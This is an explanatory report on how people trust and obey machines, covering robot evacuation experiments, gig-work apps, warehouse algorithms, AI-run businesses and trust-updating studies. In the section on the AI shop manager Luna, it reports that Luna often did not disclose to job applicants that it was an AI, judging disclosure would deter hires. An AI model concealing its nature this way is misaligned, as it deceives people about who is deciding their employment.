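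But the emergency was not the only difference. In the maze, the robot failed at the same job it then offered to do again, which is much stronger evidence against trusting it than getting lost on the way to a conference room. The volunteers in the mock fire also had a physical robot in front of them. A direct test would give people the same robot, the same earlier mistakes and the same choice of exits, with and without smoke. The VR equipment can track pupil size and grip strength, two signs of stress, so researchers could also check whether the most frightened people were the most obedient.

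The last explanation is that participants knew they were safe. No university would let a robot lead students into a real fire, so a student who follows one past an exit risks nothing and may be curious about what happens next. Hong presents the behaviour of people whose robot switched off as a sign that participants took the danger seriously, but someone who treated the simulation as a game would also hide from a gunman when left alone, because that is the obvious move, and follow a guide who offered to lead the way.

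Experiments with higher stakes would help to settle this. In 2023 Holbrook and colleagues were adding a full-body suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries painful. If people wearing the suit still followed the robot towards the gunman, it would be harder to argue that they were only playing along. The experiment still would not match a real emergency, and Wagner warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results apply to one.

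These explanations may all be partly right. If people followed the robot because of the experimenter or because they felt safe, fewer would follow a bad robot in a real fire. If they followed it because of stress, the share could be higher than 59%. The shutdown comparison shows that the robot's instructions changed what people did, but not whether the share would be higher or lower in a real fire.

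### One emergency each

Each participant in these experiments faced a single emergency with a robot they had just encountered. Some people will therefore follow a machine's instructions within minutes of encountering it, even when it has given them reason for doubt.

The minutes participants spent following the robot before the emergency could have influenced their behavior, since following it may already have begun to feel normal. The volunteers in the mock fire had followed the robot down a hallway shortly before the alarm, and the VR participants had followed it on a tour of two buildings. The VR team counteracted this by having participants walk around freely and lead the robot out of the first building. To measure the effect of following the robot beforehand, they would need another group who first met it when the emergency began.

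Each person faced only one emergency, so the experiments can't show whether people get used to following a robot. If 59% follow it the first time, the share at the tenth emergency might be 90% or 10%. The experiments also can't show whether the same people would follow the robot again after it had led them towards a fire. The only hint is that the six people who saw the dark room said they would not.

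In 2022 Wagner and colleagues planned to bring people back for a series of sessions and track how their trust changed. Such experiments could understate how readily obedience becomes routine. The first emergency surprises participants, but those who return will expect another and may look for the exits in advance, which would make them more careful than people in an ordinary office.

Outside the laboratory, people would get used to evacuation robots mostly through drills, because real fires are rare. In a drill, following the robot does no harm and nobody finds out whether another exit would have been safer, so people could get used to obeying it without learning how good its directions are. Frequent false alarms could instead make people less likely to obey it.

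## How do workers respond when software is their manager?

Unlike participants in evacuation experiments, drivers, couriers and warehouse staff take instructions from machines all day and can lose money or their jobs if they refuse. They may obey software they don't trust, so researchers learn more about trust from interviews and from how workers get around the software's instructions than from whether they obey.

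### What the software does

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on algorithmic management and describes six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers use the software to restrict what workers can see, recommend what they should do, record their behaviour, rate their performance, reward those who do well and replace those who don't.

A ride-hailing app can do all six. It may hide a passenger's destination until the driver accepts the trip, and recommend areas where fares are high. It logs the journey and collects the passenger's rating. Drivers who complete enough trips may earn a bonus, and those whose ratings fall too low may lose their accounts.

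Delivery apps set a deadline for each order. In *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described couriers who ran red lights and rode against traffic to arrive on time. The average delivery in China took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016. Couriers who broke traffic rules to meet a deadline also gave the software data showing that the deadline was achievable, which could lead to tighter deadlines on later orders.

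In warehouses, a scanner can direct workers to each item and time the gaps between scans. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) reported that Amazon's system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. A Baltimore warehouse dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year.

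### Accepting the ride and dodging the next one

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers for *Working with Machines*, an early study of management by software. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request, and they risked losing their accounts if they turned down too many. They generally accepted, but they found ways to avoid requests they didn't want. Some switched off the app in neighbourhoods they thought were unsafe. Others wanted a break without logging off and losing an hourly bonus, so they parked among other ride-hailing cars, where they were less likely to get a request.

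The same drivers were less likely to follow the app when it showed them where fares had risen. High fares could disappear before a driver arrived, and some drivers learned to ignore the fare map. The app penalized drivers for refusing passengers but not for ignoring the map, so the map was closer to advice than to an instruction, and drivers judged it by their experience.

Workers who work around an app may still accept it. Cameron (2024), in *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job*, followed the ride-hailing industry for seven years and found that many drivers liked the work. Some mostly followed the app's prompts, while others manipulated the information they gave it. Both groups felt they were making skilful choices and kept putting effort into work that benefited the company. Cameron warns that these frequent small choices can distract drivers from larger problems with the job.

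Drivers can also act together. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps at the same time. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. Kellogg and colleagues also describe workers who organize on online forums or challenge the software in court.

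### How often packers ignore instructions

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022, *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*) measured how often workers get around software, which interviews don't show. They studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm told workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it to leave as little empty space as possible. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages.

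On average, these departures made packing slower. The researchers distinguished two causes. Sometimes workers had information that the algorithm lacked, for example that an item was bulkier than its listed size. At other times, the prescribed arrangement was so fiddly that workers couldn't or didn't want to reproduce it. They often solved the problem by taking a larger box.

Workers may switch boxes mainly for awkward orders that would take longer anyway, so comparing average packing times can't show whether switching was a mistake. The researchers therefore ran a randomized experiment. They predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to prescribe a larger box for those packages from the start. Switching on these packages fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

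Workers therefore often seem to have departed from the instructions reasonably, because the instructions were poor. Some of the wasted time came from trying the prescribed box first, and a stricter rule against switching would not have saved it. But larger boxes use more cardboard and more space in a lorry, so a switch that saved time was not necessarily worthwhile.

### Letting a robot assign the work

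Workers may accept a machine's instructions more willingly if it organizes the work well. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*. Each participant worked with another person and a robot to fetch and assemble parts. In one version, the participant assigned all the jobs. In another, participants chose their own jobs and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything.

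Teams were more efficient when the robot assigned some or all of the work, and participants preferred to give it control. One reason may be that people were poor at dividing work when a robot was on the team. They took on more than their share, more so than when all their teammates were human.

Participants still valued human teammates more than robots, but authority over the team raised their opinion of a robot more than their opinion of a person. They seem to have accepted the robot's control because it made the team work better, not because they liked the robot more as a colleague. Unlike a delivery app, the robot had no power over anyone's pay and did not shorten the next deadline when a team worked quickly.

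In a later set of experiments, reported in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming* (2017), Gombolay and colleagues found that people were less aware of what their team was doing when the robot made the scheduling decisions. This would make it harder for them to take over if the robot's plan failed.

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), by Bai, Dai and colleagues, reports a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Some workers received lists of items to collect from a machine, and others from a person. The same rule determined the lists in both groups, but workers thought the machine's process was fairer, and those who got their lists from the machine collected items about 16% to 18% faster. The difference lasted beyond the first day, so novelty was not the only cause. One possible explanation is that a person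 who hands out work may have favourites, and workers may have suspected this even when it wasn't true.

### A shop run by an AI called Luna

Most algorithmic management automates a few narrow decisions. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, has given much more of a manager's job to an AI called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in the city's Cow Hollow district, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

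Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked, so applicants could go through an interview without knowing that their manager would be an AI. Luna said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it might put off good applicants. Moneywise reports that one of the first hires, a clerk named Felix, was wary at first because of AI scams, which was sensible given that the interviewer kept the camera off.

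Once the shop was open, Luna watched it through security cameras and photos, and communicated by phone and email. It made many mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

Staff learned to ignore some of Luna's instructions. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* interview in which Felix said he sometimes ignored requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Felix was right not to pull up the cover, and probably right to stay with the customers.

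Workers could ignore a request from Luna more easily than the limits built into the payment system. When two doctors visited in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty could not sell them anything, because nobody had authorized staff to take payments. In September a reporter from the news site SFGate had to order a soda from Luna by telephone because Felix, who was standing at the counter, could not sell it himself. Slashdot quotes the reporter's account, in which Luna misheard the brand name Olipop and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

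### The dismissal in August

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. Amazon's software was generating dismissals years earlier, so whether Luna was first depends on what counts as an AI boss. Luna reasoned in words about one person's record rather than applying a productivity target, as Amazon's software did.

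The dismissal also depended heavily on people. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would lead to a written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. It then lost track of the handbook. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* reports that Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the rules and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna at first recommended only a formal warning, and agreed to dismissal after further prompting. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

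The question about "the right fit" invited Luna to consider dismissal. Andon Labs later replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the same prompts, they show how models respond to a manager already thinking about dismissal, but not whether the models would fire anyone unprompted.

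Accounts of the preceding months conflict. The Next Web reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but The Star reports that it routinely forgave the lateness. *AI may be in charge but its performance review says needs improvement* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that Luna never criticized anyone for being late and approved every request for time off. All three accounts are consistent with the view of Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner.

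The employee seems to have tested how much Luna would tolerate. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, describes a request to buy snacks with the company card. Luna approved it and then reversed the decision, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. When the employee announced another trip to the store, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Counting how often staff disobeyed would treat this case the same as Felix's, even though Felix disobeyed Luna to avoid leaving the shop unattended and this employee was about to leave it unattended against Luna's instructions.

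### How the staff got used to Luna

At least one of the remaining employees was not frightened by the dismissal. He had worked at the shop part-time since it opened, and told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He described the dismissed colleague as unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried about Luna's failure to make money.

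By September, Felix was calling Luna a "decent manager" and praising its flexibility about time off. He also said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with the AI keeping a checklist. He had gone from wary to relaxed in about five months, but this does not show that he had come to trust Luna's judgement. He seems to have learned which instructions mattered and which he could safely ignore, and that is closer to learning how accurate a machine is than to getting used to it.

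The model behind Luna also changed during this time. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model at the time of the dismissal, while The Next Web names the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. By December, a screen in the shop displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2, as a photo published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows. A change in staff behaviour could therefore reflect a better model as well as greater familiarity.

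### Mona and the wall of shame

In mid-April, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by another AI, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hires the staff and orders the supplies, and human baristas make and serve the coffee. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI posted job listings, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers on its own.

Mona's orders soon became a joke among the staff. In the first week of stocktaking, it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of what followed. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches.

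Baristas at a café managed by the AI chatbot Mona put the chatbot's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Kajetan Grzelczak, the barista who made the display, called it a "wall of shame" and said, "Ordering isn't really her strong suit" (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). Employees who mocked a human manager's mistakes in front of customers would risk offending the manager, but the baristas had no such worry with Mona. The display also brought the café publicity.

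Some of Mona's mistakes caused problems for the baristas. It often messaged them outside their working hours. It also ordered far too much bread on some days and none on others, so the café sometimes had no sandwiches to sell, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*. The baristas could correct Mona's idea about the eggs before it did any harm, but they couldn't make sandwiches when it hadn't ordered bread.

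The staff's corrections make it hard to judge how well either AI manages. If baristas quietly prevent the worst mistakes, the café will look better run than it is. Even with their help, the café had little money left by early May. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports sales of more than $5,700 since the opening and less than $5,000 left of the original budget.

### Why these jobs are unusual

Luna's and Mona's employees can laugh at their managers with little risk. Andon Labs itself employs the staff in San Francisco, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and has said that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. A courier who ignores a delivery app has no such protection. Couriers and baristas may have equally low opinions of the software that directs them, but the couriers obey it much more closely.

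The sample is also tiny. Luna had hired two or three people before the dismissal, and the press has quoted only a few of them and one of the baristas. They all chose to take or keep a job under an AI manager. Someone who hated the idea could have turned down the offer or left, and would then be missing from the interviews.

Press attention may have affected how everyone behaved. The shop's website, Andon Market, advertises coverage in *The New York Times*, USA Today and NBC News, and Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs. Employees who expect reporters to visit have a reason to be good-humoured, and Andon Labs has a reason to step in before anyone comes to harm. The shop is also quiet, so an employee who ignores Luna rarely does much damage. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people treat a weak AI manager than of how they would treat one that controlled their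 wages.

### Europe's rules for automated managers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to companies that use automated systems to organize paid work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery companies. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put it into effect.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end their contract. Companies must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the training and authority to override decisions, and must be protected from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, companies must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and have a person review it, and the company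 must reply to a review request within two weeks. The directive also bans companies from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

A law can require a person to make the decision, but requiring that person to take care is harder. Luna's dismissal of the employee who had been late might well have satisfied the directive, because it was reviewed and carried out by people who knew the employee's record and had raised the matter themselves. But a reviewer at a large platform who has to approve hundreds of account closures a day may know only what the software reports, and automation bias could turn the review into a formality.

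In mid-August, less than four months before the deadline, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) described EU countries' progress in adopting the rules as slow. The Czech government had published a draft law by then, but expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany's government was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). A separate German law tightened checks on undeclared work in delivery services, but Eurofound does not count it as adopting the directive (*Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

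Another part of the directive, which presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, has also drawn attention away from the rules on software. *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that the German debate has increasingly narrowed to workers' legal status. Countries also have considerable freedom in how they write the directive into law, so a courier's protection may depend on the country.

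The German government did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. The directive would probably not cover a conventional employer that put an AI in charge of its staff. It probably would not cover the café in Stockholm either, because the baristas there serve customers at a counter and do not find work through a platform.

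## How does trust change from one decision to the next?

Over about five months at Andon Market, Felix learned which of his AI manager's instructions he could ignore. Psychologists study the same kind of learning over minutes by showing people a machine's answers one at a time. After each answer, they ask how much people trust the machine or how likely it is to be right next time. The two questions differ, but both measure an attitude that people revise as they see results.

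### A simple rule

Suppose trust is a number from 0 to 1, and an outcome counts as 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. After each outcome, trust moves part of the way towards it:

$$\text{new trust} = \text{old trust} + \text{rate} \times (\text{outcome} - \text{old trust})$$

If the rate is 0.1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure, trust that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after one success and about 0.70 after five. A single failure then lowers it to about 0.49, just below where it started.

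Over a long period, trust hovers around the level $T$ at which gains and losses balance. For a machine that is right a share $p$ of the time, this is where

$$0.1\,p\,(1-T) = 0.3\,(1-p)\,T$$

If the machine is right 90% of the time, trust settles near 0.75. If trust rose after correct advice at the same rate as it fell after errors, it would settle at 0.9, matching the machine's accuracy.

These rates are invented, but they also produce a threshold like one that researchers have observed. Someone whose trust starts at 0.5 will on average gain trust only in a machine that is right more than 75% of the time. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues varied a system's accuracy and found that trust seemed to rise when accuracy was above about 70% and fall when it was below. Under the rule, however, the threshold depends on a person's starting trust. Someone who starts at 0.75 will on average lose trust in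 any machine that is right less than 90% of the time.

### What measured rates look like

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory 40 times. Each time, participants chose which of two pictures they thought they had seen before, saw a machine's recommendation, and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the machine from 0 to 100. The machine was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

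Trust rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points after a right recommendation and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong one. Failures therefore moved trust about three times as far as successes. The rule's rate for failures need not have been three times its rate for successes, because trust was fairly high and had further to fall than to rise. At a trust level of 75, a rate of 0.05 for both would produce a gain of 1.25 points and a loss of 3.75.

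The final ratings suggest a smaller imbalance. Trust ended at 57, 74 and 82 for the machines that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If trust had settled by then, the rate at which it adjusted after failures was roughly 1.4 to 2 times the rate after successes. This estimate is rough because it treats a trust rating as if it were a guess about accuracy.

Trust doesn't always change faster after failures than after successes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people an AI's guess at which of several colours had the most dots, and its confidence in that guess. Participants judged whether the AI was right and then learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so they could learn only from the feedback. The AI was right half the time, but it overstated its confidence to some people and understated it to others.

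Li and Steyvers fitted a rule that updates trust on a log-odds scale, where a probability $v$ becomes $\log(v/(1-v))$, so its rates can't be compared directly with the invented ones. The rates for general trust were 0.46 after an error and 0.29 after a success for the overconfident AI, and 0.14 and 0.51 for the underconfident AI.

To see what these rates mean, take someone who thinks the AI has a 65% chance of being right when it reports 50% confidence.

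| Version of the AI | After one error | After one success |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 58% | 67% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 69% |

People seem to have given more weight to the outcomes that best showed how the AI's confidence was off, which were confident mistakes from an overconfident AI and hesitant right answers from an underconfident one. They also learned fast. People with the overconfident AI judged its answers correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten.

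### Beliefs that don't move

An ideal learner would not use a fixed rate for a machine whose accuracy never changes. The first few results would matter a lot and the hundredth hardly at all. If a starting belief $p_0$ is worth $S$ past results, then after $c$ successes and $f$ failures the belief should be

$$\frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

Someone who starts with 60% trust, and gives that starting belief as much weight as ten past results, should drop to 6/11, or about 55%, after one failure. The rate, meaning the fraction of the gap between current trust and the new result that trust moves, falls from about 0.09 for the first result to 0.02 for the fortieth. A fixed rate makes more sense if the machine may be getting better or worse, because it gradually reduces the weight of old results.

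*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared 240 people with this ideal learner. Each person worked with a simulated AI on ten questions about grammar, ten about travel plans and ten about pictures. They could answer each question themselves or let the AI do it. They then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

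That average is misleading. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) re-examined the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the estimates had not moved at all. The rest moved about 19% of the distance to the outcome, which was close to the ideal learner's adjustment. People usually made no adjustment rather than a half-sized one, and occasionally made a full one, most often when the result was a big surprise.

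People may learn something from a result without changing their estimate, because the ideal change is often only three or four points and they may not bother to move a slider that far. But some people never changed an estimate in all 30 trials, and lack of surprise can't explain this, since their results were about as surprising as everyone else's.

Biswas and colleagues also tested which of several rules best described each person's ten estimates on a task. A flat line fit best in 35.5% of cases, and a rule with separate rates for successes and failures, like the one above, fit best in 26.1%. These shares are uncertain because, when the researchers simulated people who followed each of these rules, their method correctly identified the flat line only 60% of the time and the rule with separate rates only 40% of the time.

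### An early error or a late one

The fixed-rate rule and the ideal learner differ on when an error harms trust most. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in 14 answers, and a person's trust starts at 0.5. Suppose also that the ideal learner gives this starting belief the same weight as two past results.

| | Drop caused by the error | Trust after all 14 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rates, error first | 0.15 | 0.83 |
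| Fixed rates, error last | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Ideal learner, error first | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Ideal learner, error last | 0.06 | 0.88 |

If trust changes at fixed rates, a late error lowers it more than an early one because there is more trust to lose. An ideal learner loses less trust after a late error because the machine already has a good record, and the learner's final level of trust doesn't depend on the order of errors and successes.

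In an experiment at Eindhoven University of Technology, people behaved more like the ideal learner. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, but it fell less after late ones. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors. People who had already received good advice apparently trusted the algorithm less after a mistake but kept following its advice.

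In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse. Their 364 participants played military operators or social media moderators and watched an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first.

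Part of the disagreement probably comes from when the researchers measured trust. Freel and colleagues measured it only once, after the last image, so people who saw the error first had 13 right answers afterward to regain trust, while people who saw it last had none. Trust also varied with the seriousness of the error, averaging 2.72 after a serious final error and 3.35 after a minor one. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Clear differences in trust appeared only among the military operators.

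Manne (2025) describes research at the University at Buffalo with a similar result. People tended to forgive an AI's small mistakes, especially if they had heard that it was competent, but a major mistake destroyed trust no matter how the AI had been presented. A rule that counts every failure as 0 can't capture this difference unless it uses a higher rate for more harmful errors.

How much a wrong recommendation lowers trust can also depend on what the person did with it. In the picture experiment, trust fell by 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer to follow a wrong recommendation, and by 3.7 points when they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues interpret this difference as a bias, because the machine was equally wrong both times. But people who followed the machine may have trusted it more at that moment, and so had more trust to lose.

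Correct recommendations raised trust more when they fixed a mistake (1.9 points) than when they confirmed a right answer (1.2 points). That seems reasonable if trust means expecting a machine to help, since confirming what people already know doesn't help them much.

### How trust recovers

Under the invented rates, it takes about five successes to undo the failure that lowered trust from 0.70 to 0.49. A failure at 0.90 lowers trust to 0.63 and takes 13 successes to undo. Recovery slows as trust rises because each success closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1.

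*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* reports an experiment in which 68 people saw a chatbot answer 20 trivia questions and get the third one wrong. Trust dropped at once, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each person received one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback. Recovery did not differ between the aids. With only about 23 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and since everyone received an aid, it can't show whether any of them helped.

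Trust can also fail to recover at all. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the most common colour in a display 300 times, with recommendations from a machine. For one group, the machine's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Under the invented rule, trust would dip to just under 0.3 and then climb above 0.9. But the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, where the research took place, reports that trust kept falling through all 300 trials, even after the machine reached 100% accuracy.

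A bad start seems to have been the problem, because trust did rise in a group whose machine improved from 70% to 100%. The lab suggests that people who had decided the machine was unreliable stopped checking its answers. They got no direct feedback, so they would not have noticed it improving. Unnoticed successes alone would leave trust flat, so for trust to keep falling, people must have kept noticing failures, or what they took to be failures.

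### When nobody says who was right

People often never learn whether advice was right. Biswas and colleagues cite research by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback used rules of thumb that led them to rely on a machine both too much and too little. An obvious rule of thumb is to assume the machine is right when it agrees with you.

Judging a machine by how often it agrees with one's own answers works badly for people who are often wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person gets 80% of such questions right, and the person's errors are independent of the machine's. The person and the machine will agree 50% of the time if the machine is guessing at random, and 80% of the time if it is perfect. The perfect machine will therefore seem wrong on one question in five. For a person who is right 60% of the time, agreement rises only from 50% to 60%, so the people who most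 need a good machine are the least able to recognise one. A machine that makes the same mistakes as the person, or simply agrees with whatever they think, will always seem right to them.

People are also more easily persuaded by a machine when other information agrees with it. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, describes research in which people making predictions were much more likely to follow an AI when its recommendation happened to be close to the previous year's figure. When the two conflicted, people relied on intuition instead.

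Simply taking advice from an AI can also raise people's confidence in it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. In the first experiment, 200 people could ask for a plan written by ChatGPT, and they did for 81% of the events. Those who asked became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves.

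People who ask for advice may differ from people who don't, so in the second experiment the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would receive it. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Nobody told the participants whether their plans were any good. They may have treated a fluent, plausible plan as a success, in which case trust will grow with every answer that looks right.

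Some of that confidence was deserved. In the first experiment, plans made with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it. But the researchers had removed one important step from each of the AI's plans, and people who took the advice were less likely to include the missing step. It appeared in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for people who declined the advice.

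### From one task to another

A chatbot that writes good emails may still plan bad holidays. Biswas and colleagues tested whether people form separate beliefs about an AI's ability at different tasks. They made their simulated AI right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions, and gave people the tasks in random order.

People carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. If one person ended a task with a belief 10 points higher than another's, that person tended to start the next task 3 to 4 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's next starting belief, as long as the analysis left out what they had believed at the end of that task. Optimistic people giving high estimates for every task could produce the first result, but not the second, because the order of tasks was random.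 Experience on one task seems to have changed what people expected on the next by changing their opinion of the AI.

By the researchers' standard, a rational person judges the AI afresh on each unrelated task. That is probably too strict for everyday use. A company that builds a good grammar checker may also be good at building a travel planner, so success with one is weak evidence that the other will work. In this experiment, though, someone who saw the AI get nine out of ten picture questions right and carried that impression over to the grammar task would expect far too much of it.

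People were more likely to let the AI answer when they expected it to be accurate, and less likely when they were confident in their own ability. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports a similar link in an experiment on spotting deepfakes, where a model of each person's changing trust helped explain how willing they were to agree with the AI.

### Which patterns hold up

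The most consistent pattern, at least when researchers measure trust in points, is that failures lower trust more than successes raise it. Yang and colleagues trace this to a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant for three days. Their trust in an automatic pump grew slowly while it worked and dropped sharply both times it failed. The underconfident AI is an exception, and much of the imbalance elsewhere may exist only because trust started high. These experiments don't test Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 finding that people forgive algorithms less than humans, because none of them compared a machine with a person.

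First impressions also matter, but more for reliance than for trust. The Eindhoven dissertation *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) concludes that early experiences can anchor behaviour and make people temporarily rely on AI too much or too little, and that familiarity makes people more tolerant of errors. That tolerance is useful unless the machine has become worse, in which case it is dangerous.

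Trust usually recovers when people can see that the machine is right again. The time this takes varies too much between experiments to give a general figure. Trust recovered quickly in the legal cases and more gradually in the trivia questions, but it never recovered in the Dalhousie group that began with a machine no better than chance.

People differ so much that an average trust curve may describe few of them. Before seeing any results, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation rated the AI's accuracy about 8 points higher. Their ratings did not always converge with experience. Among those who used the 70% accurate machine in the picture experiment, final trust averaged 57 points, with a standard deviation of 26. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of these people ended below 31 or above 83.

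Some people also learn much faster than others. Li and Steyvers gave one group an AI that was more often right when it reported low confidence. By the last 20 trials, 44% of this group still judged its answers correctly no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of people given other versions of the AI. Learners and non-learners both started out expecting the AI to be right more often when it was confident, but after a wrong answer, the learners revised that expectation about 30 times as fast.

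## How long does it take for reliance on a machine to become routine?

Most experiments on how trust changes end within an hour. Fewer researchers have followed people over several sessions, weeks or months. Some measured how often people let a machine act without approval. Others measured how willing people said they were to hand over a task, how closely they watched the machine, or how well they did the task without it. These measures can change at different speeds. For example, a driver might stop checking an app's routes within a week and still be able to find the way without it a year later.

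### Ten minutes of AI help

People can do worse on their own after 10 to 15 minutes of using an AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

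Some participants had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 beside the problems. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". After five to 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

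| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

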